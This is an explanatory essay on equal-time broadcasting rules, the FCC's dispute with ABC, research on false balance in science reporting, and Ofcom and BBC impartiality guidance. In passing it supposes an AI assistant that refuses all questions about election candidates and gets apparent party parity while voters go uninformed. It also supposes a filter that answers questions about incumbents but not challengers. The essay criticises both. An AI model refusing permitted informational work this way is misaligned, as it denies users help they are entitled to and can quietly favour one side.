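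Tani (2026) reported in early July, in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, that the show had already cut its bookings of candidates since February. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), ABC's lawyers later told a court that the show had stopped hosting candidates altogether in the months before the November elections. They also said that the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel's interview with Talarico, by then the Democratic nominee, ran on YouTube instead of on air.

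ABC had an interest in showing that the FCC had frightened it, much as broadcasters did when they gave evidence of the fairness doctrine's chilling effect in the 1980s. But Tani reported the fall in bookings six weeks before ABC sued, and anyone can check who appeared on the programme. It is harder to tell why bookings fell, because from April onwards ABC faced both an equal-time inquiry and a threat to its licences, and the guest list alone cannot show how much each contributed. The cut in bookings began before the licence review, which suggests that the inquiry had some effect by itself.

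### What the judge decided

ABC, Disney and the eight stations sued the FCC on August 18, arguing that the agency was using investigations and early licence reviews to punish them for programmes the Trump administration disliked. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the FCC replied that the district court had no power to hear the case because Congress requires challenges to FCC orders to go to the appeals courts. The FCC also argued that an injunction would "hobble" its discrimination inquiry, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*.

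On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan refused to dismiss the case and temporarily blocked the early review of the licences. She found that ABC was likely to show that the review was retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, and wrote that this was "not a close case". She relied heavily on public statements by the president and Carr, counting eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. The FCC had argued that the court should wait until the agency refused a renewal. AliKhan disagreed, reasoning that the proceedings themselves were risky enough to deter "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" from speaking.

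This is a preliminary injunction, which protects ABC only while the case continues. AliKhan granted only part of ABC's request, according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026). By early December there were no reports of an appeal.

The injunction concerned the licence reviews and did not settle whether *The View* is a news interview programme, whether the January notice's interpretation of the exemption is correct, or whether section 315 is constitutional. The first question is before the FCC in the separate proceeding on ABC's petition, and the agency does not appear to have ruled on it. A station deciding whether to interview a candidate therefore knows more about what the FCC may do to its licence than about whether it would have to give the candidate's opponents airtime.

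### The case for enforcement

The FCC argues that the airwaves are a valuable public resource and that Congress made fairness to candidates a condition of using them. In its view, Congress put "bona fide" in the exemptions to keep stations from stretching them to serve a political agenda. The agency adds that the rule does not forbid any interviews.

This argument has some merit. If Jerry Springer's programme counts as a news interview, few talk shows remain subject to the rule, and a producer could book only one party's candidates for years without owing their opponents any airtime. ABC replies that Congress accepted that risk, quoting a 1976 appeals court decision which found that Congress "knowingly faced risks of political favoritism" to get more coverage of campaigns. That is a good answer under current law, but in giving it ABC also concedes that the exemption can protect favouritism.

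The FCC's argument is weaker when it comes to its own precedents. It plays down the 2002 ruling on *The View* as a letter from a staff member, and the 2006 ruling on Leno as a staff decision that contradicted the commissioners' decision on Paar. But staff also wrote the January notice, and the commissioners themselves had moved to the broader reading in 1984. The Future of Free Speech (2026), an advocacy group, and other civil-liberties organisations objected that the 2002 ruling had stood for 24 years and that the government may not penalise a station for relying on it in good faith.

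Supporters of enforcement also point to the imbalance in guests. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, counted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials on late-night shows in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*. The equal-time rule would not necessarily correct this imbalance, because an appearance by an elected official who is not running for office does not trigger it. The count also does not show how many Republicans declined an invitation. The fairness doctrine was better suited to addressing concerns that late-night television leans left.

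Critics of the FCC say that it left talk radio alone. Section 315 applies to any "broadcasting station", and the law firm Wiley advised its clients in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026) that the January guidance would appear to cover radio equally. Yet the notice addresses only television stations. ABC complains that the agency has shown no sign of applying the same reading to radio hosts, and Terry and Ugland's article is about this contrast. The FCC may have only started with television, and it could still turn to radio. Counting candidates' appearances on talk radio and stations' offers to their opponents would test the criticism better than the wording of the notice does.

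One supporter's stated goal makes the charge more plausible. Daniel Suhr, president of the Center for American Rights, devised the legal theory behind the FCC's pressure on the networks. According to On the Media's *The FCC’s Pressure Campaign to Reshape Broadcast TV*, Suhr wants network television to look more like AM radio. That goal concerns which opinions viewers hear, and a rule about equal minutes for candidates was not designed to achieve it.

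The statute treats all candidates alike, and for decades almost nobody argued about that. The dispute is about which programmes count as news and are therefore exempt. Whoever decides this can, without changing the rule's wording, exempt nearly every talk show, as the FCC did after 1984, or apply the rule only to programmes that annoy a particular government.

### Inviting nobody

A station can always comply with the equal-time rule by keeping candidates off the air. The official text of the statute on govinfo nearly states this: "No obligation is imposed" on a station to let any candidate use it. A separate provision gives candidates for federal office reasonable access to stations, but it does not require talk shows to interview them.

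The easiest way for a broadcaster to comply with the equal-time rule is often to interview no candidates. More than 60 people qualified as candidates in California's 2026 primary for governor. If *The View* had lost its exemption and given one of them eight minutes, and all the others had asked for the same, the replies would have filled eight one-hour episodes. A producer could turn down the first interview just to avoid this, without disliking any candidate. An audit of airtime would then show equal treatment, because every candidate would have received zero minutes.

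An AI assistant that declines all questions about candidates also gets a perfect score for treating the parties equally, but a voter who wants to know how two candidates differ on school funding learns nothing from it. Its silence probably doesn't affect the candidates equally, because a well-known incumbent loses less from it than a challenger whom voters are still getting to know.

When the assistant refuses, the voter at least knows that she has to look elsewhere, whereas viewers of *The View* couldn't know about an interview that the producers never booked. But the voter may not look, especially if she came to the assistant because she had no time to read several manifestos.

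Exemptions cause a similar problem for AI answers. A developer that blocks questions about candidates has to define which questions count. Suppose its filter blocks "What would the challenger do about schools?" but allows "How has our senator voted on schools?" because the second looks like a question about government. Users would then get an answer about the sitting senator but not the challenger, even though the policy doesn't mention any party. An outsider could detect this by asking matched questions about both and comparing how often the assistant refuses. They would have to report both refusal rates as well as the difference between them, because an assistant that refuses every question would show no difference.

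## What false balance in science reporting does to readers

American newspapers never had a legal duty to present contrasting views, but their reporters balanced stories out of professional habit, and they carried the habit over to science. Researchers have measured this most closely in coverage of climate change. Some have counted how often newspapers treated the human causes of warming as an open question, and others have tested what such stories lead readers to believe.

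### How common it was

The best-known count is in Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched four leading newspapers (the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post) for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and read a sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

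They sorted those stories by emphasis. They counted a story as balanced if it gave "roughly equal attention" to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations could explain the whole temperature rise. 53% of the stories were balanced. Another 35% mentioned both views but made clear that humans were contributing, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% favoured doubt about it. One Washington Post story from 1995 reported that some sceptics attributed the warming to a natural cycle, and quoted an astrophysicist at a London forecasting firm who said there was "no evidence for global warming".

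Stories from 1988 and 1989 mostly stressed the human contribution to climate change, and balance became the norm only from 1990. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, grew more confident over the same period. A balanced story therefore misled readers less in 1990 than in 2002, but the coding does not distinguish between them.

Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at coverage of what to do about the warming. Of 367 relevant stories, 78% gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. The Boykoffs considered this bias too, because scientists and the countries that signed the 1992 UN climate treaty had called for prompt action. This judgment is harder to accept, because whether governments should make cuts compulsory is partly a question of values. The 53% figure is a reasonable measure of false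 balance, but the 78% figure mostly isn't, because similar attention to both policy positions can be fair as long as the story doesn't cast doubt on the warming itself.

The practice then declined quickly. *Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017) reports that Boykoff's follow-up count of US newspapers found balanced accounts in more than a third of articles in 2003 but in only about 3% in 2006. Brüggemann and Engesser's own study covered 936 articles that leading news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the US published in 2011 and 2012. Hardly any included open debate about whether the world was warming, whether humans were the main cause, whether the effects would be serious or whether emissions had to fall.

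People who rejected the consensus still appeared in almost a fifth of the articles, more often than the IPCC did. But in over two-thirds of those articles, the journalist also portrayed them negatively, for instance by noting that they had no expertise in climate science. Writers who sympathised with them tended to make the case themselves without quoting anyone. One Daily Telegraph columnist, Christopher Booker, wrote 48% of the 77 British articles that challenged the consensus. The number of sceptics quoted is therefore a poor measure of false balance, since many journalists quoted them to rebut them.

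The largest count is by McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*. They examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and found 2,662 that took some view of what causes climate change. About 90% of these represented the science accurately, 150 (just under 6%) were falsely balanced, and another 113 denied or played down the human role. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers released climate scientists' emails and sceptics presented them as a scandal. It was highest in 2015, at 96%. Canada's National Post was the least accurate of the 17 newspapers, at 71%.

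The 2004 and 2021 figures aren't strictly comparable. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, unlike the earlier count, and left out the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal. But both studies covered the New York Times and the Washington Post, and the later one found false balance in only 7% and 4% of their relevant articles, respectively. Other researchers had cited the 2004 paper 808 times since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem. That view is out of date for how newspapers treat the cause of warming. McAllister and colleagues add that opponents of climate action have moved from denying the human role to undermining support for particular policies, which this kind of count would not detect.

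### Why reporters did it

Reporters had to consider newsworthiness as well as deadlines and accusations of bias. Brüggemann and Engesser point out that conflict is itself newsworthy, so a dissenter can turn a routine finding into a story. They describe a 1995 study in which Dearing surveyed reporters who had covered maverick scientists, including advocates of an alternative theory of what causes AIDS. The reporters' neutral stories lent these scientists credibility even though the reporters knew they were not credible, so better scientific training alone would not have fixed the problem.

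Reporters also changed whom they quoted on climate change. Scientists were the most cited sources in 1988, but government officials overtook them in 1989 and 1990 and often cited sceptics' findings. Once politicians were disputing a scientific finding, reporters could apply the balance rule they used for any other political dispute.

Opponents of climate action tried to exploit reporters' habit of balancing opposing views. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan, leaked in 1998, that an informal group from oil companies, trade associations and conservative research organisations had written at the American Petroleum Institute's Washington offices. It proposed a $600,000 media budget and a campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Tobacco companies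 had used the fairness doctrine in a similar way, but the climate planners could rely on reporters' habits without a regulator's help.

### What readers conclude about the experts

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested how false balance affects readers, using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read an article with claims for and against the link, one with only claims against it, one with only claims for it, or something unrelated. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that medical experts were divided. Believing that experts were divided statistically accounted for the link between reading the balanced article and being less certain. This fits the idea that readers treat a debate as a clue to the state of the evidence, though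 this kind of analysis can't prove which belief changed first.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker found that coverage giving contrarians and climate scientists an equal voice lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement, particularly among supporters of free markets. Corbett and Durfee (2004), however, found that adding a disagreeing expert to an article had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, whereas mentioning other studies with opposite results did. Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that conflicting articles made one scientific issue seem more uncertain and another less so.

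Readers who learn only that one expert says yes and another says no may reasonably guess that the profession is split. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, therefore told all his participants exactly how the experts were divided.

Koehler began with three online experiments about films, each with between 184 and 281 participants after exclusions. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and then estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Critics had widely praised five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the others. A control group saw only the tally. Another group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the excerpts.

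The people who read the excerpts distinguished the praised films from the others less sharply. The effect sizes were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. The largest came from the experiment in which Koehler made participants rate each excerpt, so that they had to read it. The effect was slight on the website's own scale. In the first experiment, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for the praised films from 90.0 to 88.4 out of 100.

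Koehler then gave 393 people one of four economic statements on which a panel of leading economists had voted. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy standards for cars, and 93% of the panel agreed while 2% disagreed. Another was that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 38% agreed while 36% disagreed. Everyone saw the percentages, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side.

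The comments made little difference on the issues that had split the panel. On the near-unanimous issues, they clearly reduced how much agreement people saw among the experts, and made people less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The effect was again modest. The comments blurred the distinction between near-unanimous and divided issues, and this blurring accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors left unexplained.

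The blurring was clearest when Koehler asked in general terms how much agreement there was, but it was not statistically significant when he asked how many of 20 additional economists would support the statement. People seem to have retained the numbers fairly well while forming a stronger general impression of dispute.

Some of the readers' caution about policy may have been reasonable. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax wrote that no sufficient tax was feasible worldwide. That is a reason not to rely on the tax, but it is hardly evidence against the claim that the tax is cheaper than fuel-economy standards. A reader who hesitated to base policy on the vote after seeing this comment had not necessarily misunderstood the vote.

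Koehler suggests several reasons why the tally did not fully protect people. They may fail to discount a comment even when they know it was picked for being unusual. Two opposing comments may make them picture two camps and lean towards assuming an even split. Seeing conflict may also make them feel uncertain about the whole subject. His experiments could not separate these explanations. They did count against the idea that any uninformative comment dilutes the tally, because excerpts from two typical reviews had no clear effect.

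### Telling readers where the experts stand

In 2005 the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed that reporters should keep quoting different views but also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, and tell the audience. A sentence that tells them this is called a weight-of-evidence statement. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have since adopted similar guidance. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* (Kohl, Kim and colleagues, 2016) found that showing readers how experts divided between competing claims could reduce the uncertainty that the conflict created.

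*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested whether a producer could get the same result by inviting more scientists than sceptics. It reports three laboratory experiments with 887 participants, nearly all of them students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion. In some versions three supporters of the vaccine faced three opponents, and in others five supporters faced one. An opponent always questioned the vaccine's safety and the health authorities' honesty, but a supporter answered only in some versions.

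After the discussion, students thought less well of the vaccine and were less willing to have it. Outnumbering the opponents did not reliably help. The first experiment, with 101 students, gave weak evidence that it helped when a supporter also answered the opponent, but two larger experiments, with 390 and 396 students, did not. About four in five students in the larger experiments could recall exactly how many supporters had taken part, so inattention doesn't explain the failure. They apparently did not treat the numbers as evidence. Schmid and colleagues kept the total number of arguments constant, so they tested the number of speakers and not the amount of time each view received. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that readers will work out the state of the evidence from proportions alone.

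Warning students about false balance worked somewhat better. Some students in the larger experiments read a short explanation of it before the discussion. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the damage on every measure, accounting for 2% to 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how much students' views changed. In the third, it protected their confidence in the vaccine and their willingness to have it, but had no significant effect on their general attitude. Having a supporter answer the opponent's claims worked much better, accounting for 6% to 15% of that variation in the same two experiments. The supporter addressed the false claims directly, while students who read the warning had to judge for themselves whether it applied to the discussion.

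The most encouraging result comes from three experiments on climate change in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022). Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise, and even when a view in line with the consensus appeared beside it. But people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such fall, and some of their beliefs and estimates moved closer to the science. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and Rapp recommend such statements as a way to report a consensus accurately "while allowing for fringe voices to be heard".

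Rapp, in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, attributes the effect on readers to memory. People tend to believe what they can easily recall, so they give a false claim more weight when they have seen it before. Reminding them of the consensus gives them something else to draw on.

### Why the statement worked when the tally did not

Koehler's tally was as exact as a weight-of-evidence statement can be, yet the opposing comments still affected his readers. His results probably differ from Imundo and Rapp's mainly because the two experiments made different comparisons. Koehler's control group also saw the tally, so he measured how much the comments reduced its effect. Imundo and Rapp found that people's estimates no longer fell once they had read the statement, but those estimates might still have been higher if they had read it without any contrarian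 claims.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people that shows how both results can be true. A message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of expert agreement by about 20 percentage points, and a misleading message disputing the consensus lowered them by 9. People who saw both messages gave about the same estimates as people who saw neither, and these were about 20 points lower than the estimates of people who saw only the consensus message. The misleading message attacked the consensus directly, so its effect may be larger than that of an ordinary opposing quotation.

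Wording may also matter, because a sentence can state outright that the experts agree, whereas readers have to interpret a table of percentages for themselves. Koehler thought a more vivid presentation might have helped, and cited a 2015 experiment in which a photograph of scientists representing the majority made the figures more effective. But in another 2015 study, by Kortenkamp and Basten, describing a dissenter as one of the few who disagreed did not entirely remove the effect of false balance.

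The studies also differ in subject. Many people have already heard that climate scientists agree, so a statement can remind them of it, but nobody could have known what critics thought of an unnamed film. The order of the material probably matters less. Imundo and Rapp put their statement after the contrarian view, but when Koehler moved his table of economists' votes from before the comments to after them, perceived agreement hardly changed.

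A weight-of-evidence statement therefore seems able to prevent most of the harm from false balance, at least on climate change. But if an article also quotes a refuted view, readers will probably come away with a somewhat weaker sense of the consensus than the statement alone would have given them, so the writer needs a reason for including the view that outweighs this effect.

### From what experts think to what readers think

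Many of these experiments measured what people think experts believe, which is easier to change than what people believe themselves. Supporters of the gateway belief model expect people who learn that scientists agree on climate change to become more convinced and more worried, and then more willing to support action.

Strong evidence shows that consensus messages change people's estimates of scientific agreement. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared 3,488 people who saw such a message with 3,512 who did not, and found an average effect of 0.47 standard deviations.

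Evidence for the later steps is mixed. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, assigned 1,048 Americans to four groups. One group read a news article about how climate change would raise the price of beer, and another read the same article with two sentences about the scientific consensus near the end. A third group read only a one-line consensus statement, and a control group answered the questions before reading anything. The added sentences raised people's estimates of scientific agreement about as much as the one-line statement did. Neither changed people's other attitudes to climate change. A pilot study with 472 students had found some effect on their own beliefs, but the larger study did not.

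Other researchers have found a similar gap. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports an experiment in which information about the consensus changed people's beliefs about the climate in the short run, but not their support for policy or their willingness to donate money. Cook and colleagues found that false balance also affected perceived consensus more than other attitudes. Many people have held a view on climate change for years, and a single article is a small part of what they have heard about it. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* describes a study in which 935 climate sceptics each read one newspaper article. Those given an article on climate change scored only 0.07 standard deviations higher on an overall index of beliefs, policy support and behaviour than those given a control article.

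The students in Schmid and colleagues' experiment, who had never heard of dysomeria before, did change their own attitudes and intentions. False balance may therefore do the most damage to personal beliefs on unfamiliar subjects, where people have no earlier opinion to fall back on. People also have good reason to look these subjects up.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured people's views within minutes. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), Nyhan, Porter and Wood followed Americans through four rounds of a survey, the last of which had 2,898 participants. In the first round, participants read accurate science reporting on climate change. In the next two, they might read more science reporting, an opinion article sceptical of the science, or an article about the partisan debate, according to MPR News' *Factual climate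 change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022).

Science reporting made people's beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action immediately afterwards, even among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming. Both effects faded over time, and reading sceptical opinion could weaken them further, but reading articles about the political conflict did not. This suggests that someone writing about a mixed question can describe a fight over climate policy without undoing what readers have learned about the climate.

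Nyhan and colleagues tested accurate reporting and sceptical opinion separately, so their results don't show how long the harm from a falsely balanced article lasts. That harm may fade in the same way, but readers who meet the same false claim again may not have time to forget it. In the experiments in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, repeating a sceptical claim made it more believable even to people who accept the science.

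Some effects of accurate information last much longer than those in the panel. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports the effects of advertising campaigns up to 229 days after launch. One campaign's audience was still about twice as likely as a comparison group to hold accurate beliefs about the speed of climate change. Another campaign produced a lasting rise in support for investment in green energy, and a third had no significant effect, possibly because of a badly worded question. These effects may have outlasted those of a few articles because advertisers can show people a message many times.

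As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people read falsely balanced AI answers and then reported what they thought experts believed. The effect could be weaker than in a newspaper, because an assistant usually summarises both views in its own words and the reader doesn't see two named experts disagree. It could also be stronger, because the user has asked the question and is likely to read the answer closely, and Koehler's largest effect with films came when people had to pay attention to the excerpts. A good test would include a control group like his, in which users see the weight-of-evidence statement without the opposing views. Without that group, researchers could find that the statement prevents any fall in perceived consensus but miss how much higher it would have been without the opposing views.

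## Deciding whether a question is contested or settled

A weight-of-evidence statement helps readers only if its writer has judged the evidence correctly. Reporters usually make that judgement in private, but British broadcasters make it under a published code, and people complain when they think a station got it wrong, so there is a record of how these judgements are made.

### What "due" depends on

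According to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), what due impartiality requires of a programme depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. Viewers don't expect a historical drama to treat politics as evenly as a serious documentary about a current dispute, so the drama doesn't have to be as impartial.

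News programmes must be duly accurate and duly impartial on every topic. Other programmes must be impartial only on matters that politicians, industry or the media are debating, and on policies that a public body is discussing or has decided. A broadcaster covering such a matter must air alternative views, but need not find a direct opponent for every speaker.

Inviting the other side does not by itself satisfy a balance rule. In February 2024, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered questions from a studio audience on GB News. Ofcom fined the channel £100,000 for giving him a "mostly uncontested platform" before a general election. GB News said it had planned similar programmes with other party leaders, and Labour had put its appearance on hold when Ofcom began to investigate. According to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026), the High Court upheld the fine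 in December 2026 because the channel had "no plan B". GB News is considering an appeal.

When no guest is available to represent a view, Ofcom suggests that the presenter could put the missing arguments to the guest who is present, summarise them, or quote the absent party's public statements. An AI assistant can do this more easily than GB News could, because it can always summarise an absent view without waiting for a guest to agree to appear.

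Ofcom also tells broadcasters that they do not always have to present a view that contradicts established fact or the established view of the majority. To judge whether an issue is still controversial or has been "broadly settled", they should consider factors such as independent reports for Parliament, whether scientists have established the answer, and whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions are challenging it. Ofcom's example of a settled issue is the science behind human-caused global warming.

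These factors usually lead to the same answer, but Ofcom does not rank them. Suppose a large party started to deny that humans are warming the climate. The evidence would be the same, but one of Ofcom's signs of a settled issue would have disappeared. A producer could then cite the party to justify staging a debate, or the science to justify not staging one.

### The BBC and climate science

The BBC took most of a decade to work out how to apply this to climate coverage. The BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) was the first serious attempt. Steve Jones, an emeritus professor of genetics, wrote its main report. He thought the coverage was generally very good, but Chemistry World quotes his complaint that an "over-rigid" use of the impartiality guidelines sometimes gave undue attention to marginal opinion. Jones parodied the habit with an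 imaginary broadcast in which a mathematician says two and two make four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is something like four and a half but the debate goes on.

His main real example was climate coverage, which Carbon Brief reports he called a "microcosm of false balance". He proposed that the BBC aim for "due weight", so that it would no longer give fringe scientific views the same weight as mainstream ones.

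The BBC promised a science editor and a forum for sharing scientific information, but its news programmes were slow to change. Early in 2014, *Today*, Radio 4's main morning news programme, had Lord Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who rejected mainstream climate science, discuss the subject with a leading climate scientist. The BBC later upheld a complaint about the discussion. In March 2014, Jones said BBC News was "sticking two fingers up" at its own management (Ponsford, 2014, *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'*).

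On August 10, 2017, *Today* interviewed Lawson again, this time without a scientist. He said all the experts agreed there had been no increase in extreme weather, and that the average world temperature had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. In April 2018, Ofcom ruled that the presenter had not sufficiently challenged these statements. It was the first breach Ofcom had found against the BBC since becoming its regulator in 2017, according to The Press and Journal's *BBC Radio 4 Today programme found in breach of broadcasting rules*.

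Ofcom complained that listeners got no clear signal that Lawson's view "ran counter to the weight of scientific opinion", as quoted in BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards*. Ofcom did not object to the topic. Press Gazette reports that Ofcom found the same fault in the 2014 programme, even though a scientist had taken part. The BBC aired a debate and then a solo interview, and did not say in either introduction where scientists stood.

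Lawyers and journalists described the breach differently. *Regulator finds BBC in breach of due impartiality rule* (Prosser, 2018) treated it as a breach of impartiality, while an Ofcom spokeswoman told The Independent that the programme was "not duly accurate". The confusion is understandable because the same rule on news contains both duties. Accuracy is the more useful duty for a settled question because it requires a producer to deal with a false claim whoever makes it, while a producer who only has to be impartial starts by considering who else to invite.

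*BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018) made public a four-page guide to climate coverage that Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, emailed to journalists in September 2018. In it the BBC accepted the IPCC's position as the best science available. The BBC told journalists they did not need a "denier" to balance the debate, just as they did not need someone to dispute last Saturday's football result. They could still invite sceptics to discuss how fast the climate would change or what governments should do.

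The BBC's current guidelines replaced the 2019 edition in September 2025, Broadcast reports. In the *Impartiality* section, the BBC says that on every subject, false equivalence "does not achieve impartiality" and views with less support or weaker evidence need not get similar weight. To decide whether a subject is controversial, staff consider the level of public and political contention, how topical, sensitive to audiences and serious the subject is, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion. Most of these factors concern how people behave, and the BBC does not say what to do when the last one conflicts with the others, as when a false rumour about a vaccine becomes the main news story.

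In a separate passage, the BBC tells reporters to report where consensus lies but not to describe it as self-evident or as fact, because opinion may change and a minority may be reluctant to speak. This is good advice for covering a foreign policy that every large party supports, but on evolution it would have reporters hedge something that biologists know. The BBC's phrase "consensus of opinion" implies a distinction between shared opinion and knowledge but doesn't make it explicit.

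### When "settled" lets a broadcaster off

Outside news, British broadcasters have no general duty of due accuracy, so Ofcom's test can, oddly, give a programme more freedom to dispute a settled question than a contested one. In 2007 Channel 4 showed *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary that denied that humans were warming the climate. Ofcom held that the science was settled and therefore not a matter of political controversy, so Channel 4 had no duty to balance the film's scientific claims with the mainstream view. Ofcom found a breach of impartiality only in the last part, on what climate policy does to developing countries, because policy was still in dispute.

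Calling the question settled meant that broadcasters no longer had to give airtime to people who denied the science, but it also meant that programmes made by those people did not have to include scientists. A weaker rule against materially misleading the audience still applied, and Ofcom decided that the film had not broken it. A developer who borrows the idea of a settled question should therefore still require the assistant's answer to be accurate, even when it does not have to be balanced.

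Ofcom has recently begun to use its powers on such programmes. According to The Ecologist's *Ofcom 'investigating climate denial'*, in 2026 it opened investigations into climate claims on the radio station Talk, under its rules on due impartiality and on misleading the audience. Campaigners had counted only two earlier investigations of climate broadcasts in almost 20 years. In May 2026 Ofcom had already upheld a complaint from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, after speakers on Talk claimed that it had made up temperature data. Byline Times (2026) reported that Ofcom upheld the complaint because the programme had treated the Met Office unfairly. Nobody could have complained on that ground if the false claim had named no institution.

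One of the programmes under investigation shows how hard it can be to tell a contested question from a settled one. The New World's *How toxic Talk become Britain's most investigated channel* (2026), a hostile opinion column, describes a guest who said a UN climate scenario called RCP 8.5 was discredited "junk". The presenter agreed and said scientists had dropped it, which the column denies. Climate researchers do argue about RCP 8.5, which assumes very high emissions. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that it was misleading to present it as the likely result of carrying on as usual. Ofcom will have to separate the open debate about this scenario from the settled physics that all the scenarios share. As of early December, it appears not to have issued an impartiality ruling on these programmes.

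The same questions will soon arise for text. In November 2026 Ofcom published its decisions on the *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), a new code for the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts. Ofcom has aligned it with the broadcasting code.

### Three criteria

Ofcom and the BBC both mix several tests of whether a question is open. Philosophers of education have tried to separate them, because teachers also have to decide whether to present a question as open or teach an answer to it. Robert Dearden set out much of the argument in a 1981 article on controversial issues in the curriculum, and Michael Hand took it up in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008).

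On the behavioural criterion, a question is contested if enough people disagree about it. Anyone can apply this with an opinion poll, whatever their own views. Abortion and the minimum wage count as contested, which seems right. Unfortunately, so does evolution, at least in the US, where 37% of adults told Gallup in 2024 that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. Dearden objected that this criterion lets anyone make a question controversial by asserting the opposite, even out of ignorance or self-interest. Tobacco companies did more or less that. The criterion also misses disputes the public has never heard of, such as the one over what dark matter is made of.

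Under the political criterion, a question is contested if public institutions have not taken a side. The reasoning is that a liberal democracy may teach the values it commits itself to, such as equal rights, but should let citizens make up their own minds about the rest. The BBC's *Impartiality* (2025) guidance takes a similar approach to racism. Reporters start from the position that racism is wrong, but stay impartial on related disputes, such as what to do with statues of slave traders.

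This works less well when institutions take sides for reasons largely unrelated to the merits of the question. American courts have kept creationism out of science lessons in state schools, so evolution comes out as settled, but the judges were enforcing the separation of church and state. On abortion, the result varies by country and year, although none of the decisions behind it revealed anything new about the moral status of a fetus. The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022, and France wrote a freedom to have an abortion into its constitution in 2024.

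Britain has had a national minimum wage since 1999, so an assistant that followed the political criterion strictly would treat the question of whether to have one as settled. Ofcom rejects this use of the criterion because a matter can still be one of current public policy after Parliament has settled its own policy. More seriously, if governments could settle a question by taking a position on it, they could protect any policy from criticism.

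Dearden's own proposal, the epistemic criterion, is that a question is contested if people can hold contrary views on it without being "contrary to reason". Hand defends this criterion by arguing that if schools exist largely to teach students to think rationally, a teacher who presents a well-supported answer as one option among several is misinforming them about what the evidence supports.

Evolution is settled by this criterion, because fossils, anatomy and DNA all support it and no rival theory explains them. The minimum wage involves both settled and contested questions. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum to $15 an hour by 2025 would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, with a likely range from about zero to 3.7 million. Economists can reasonably disagree within that range, but it would be hard to defend the claim that a $100 minimum would eliminate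 no jobs. Even an exact figure would not settle whether the losses were worth the raises that 17 million other workers would get.

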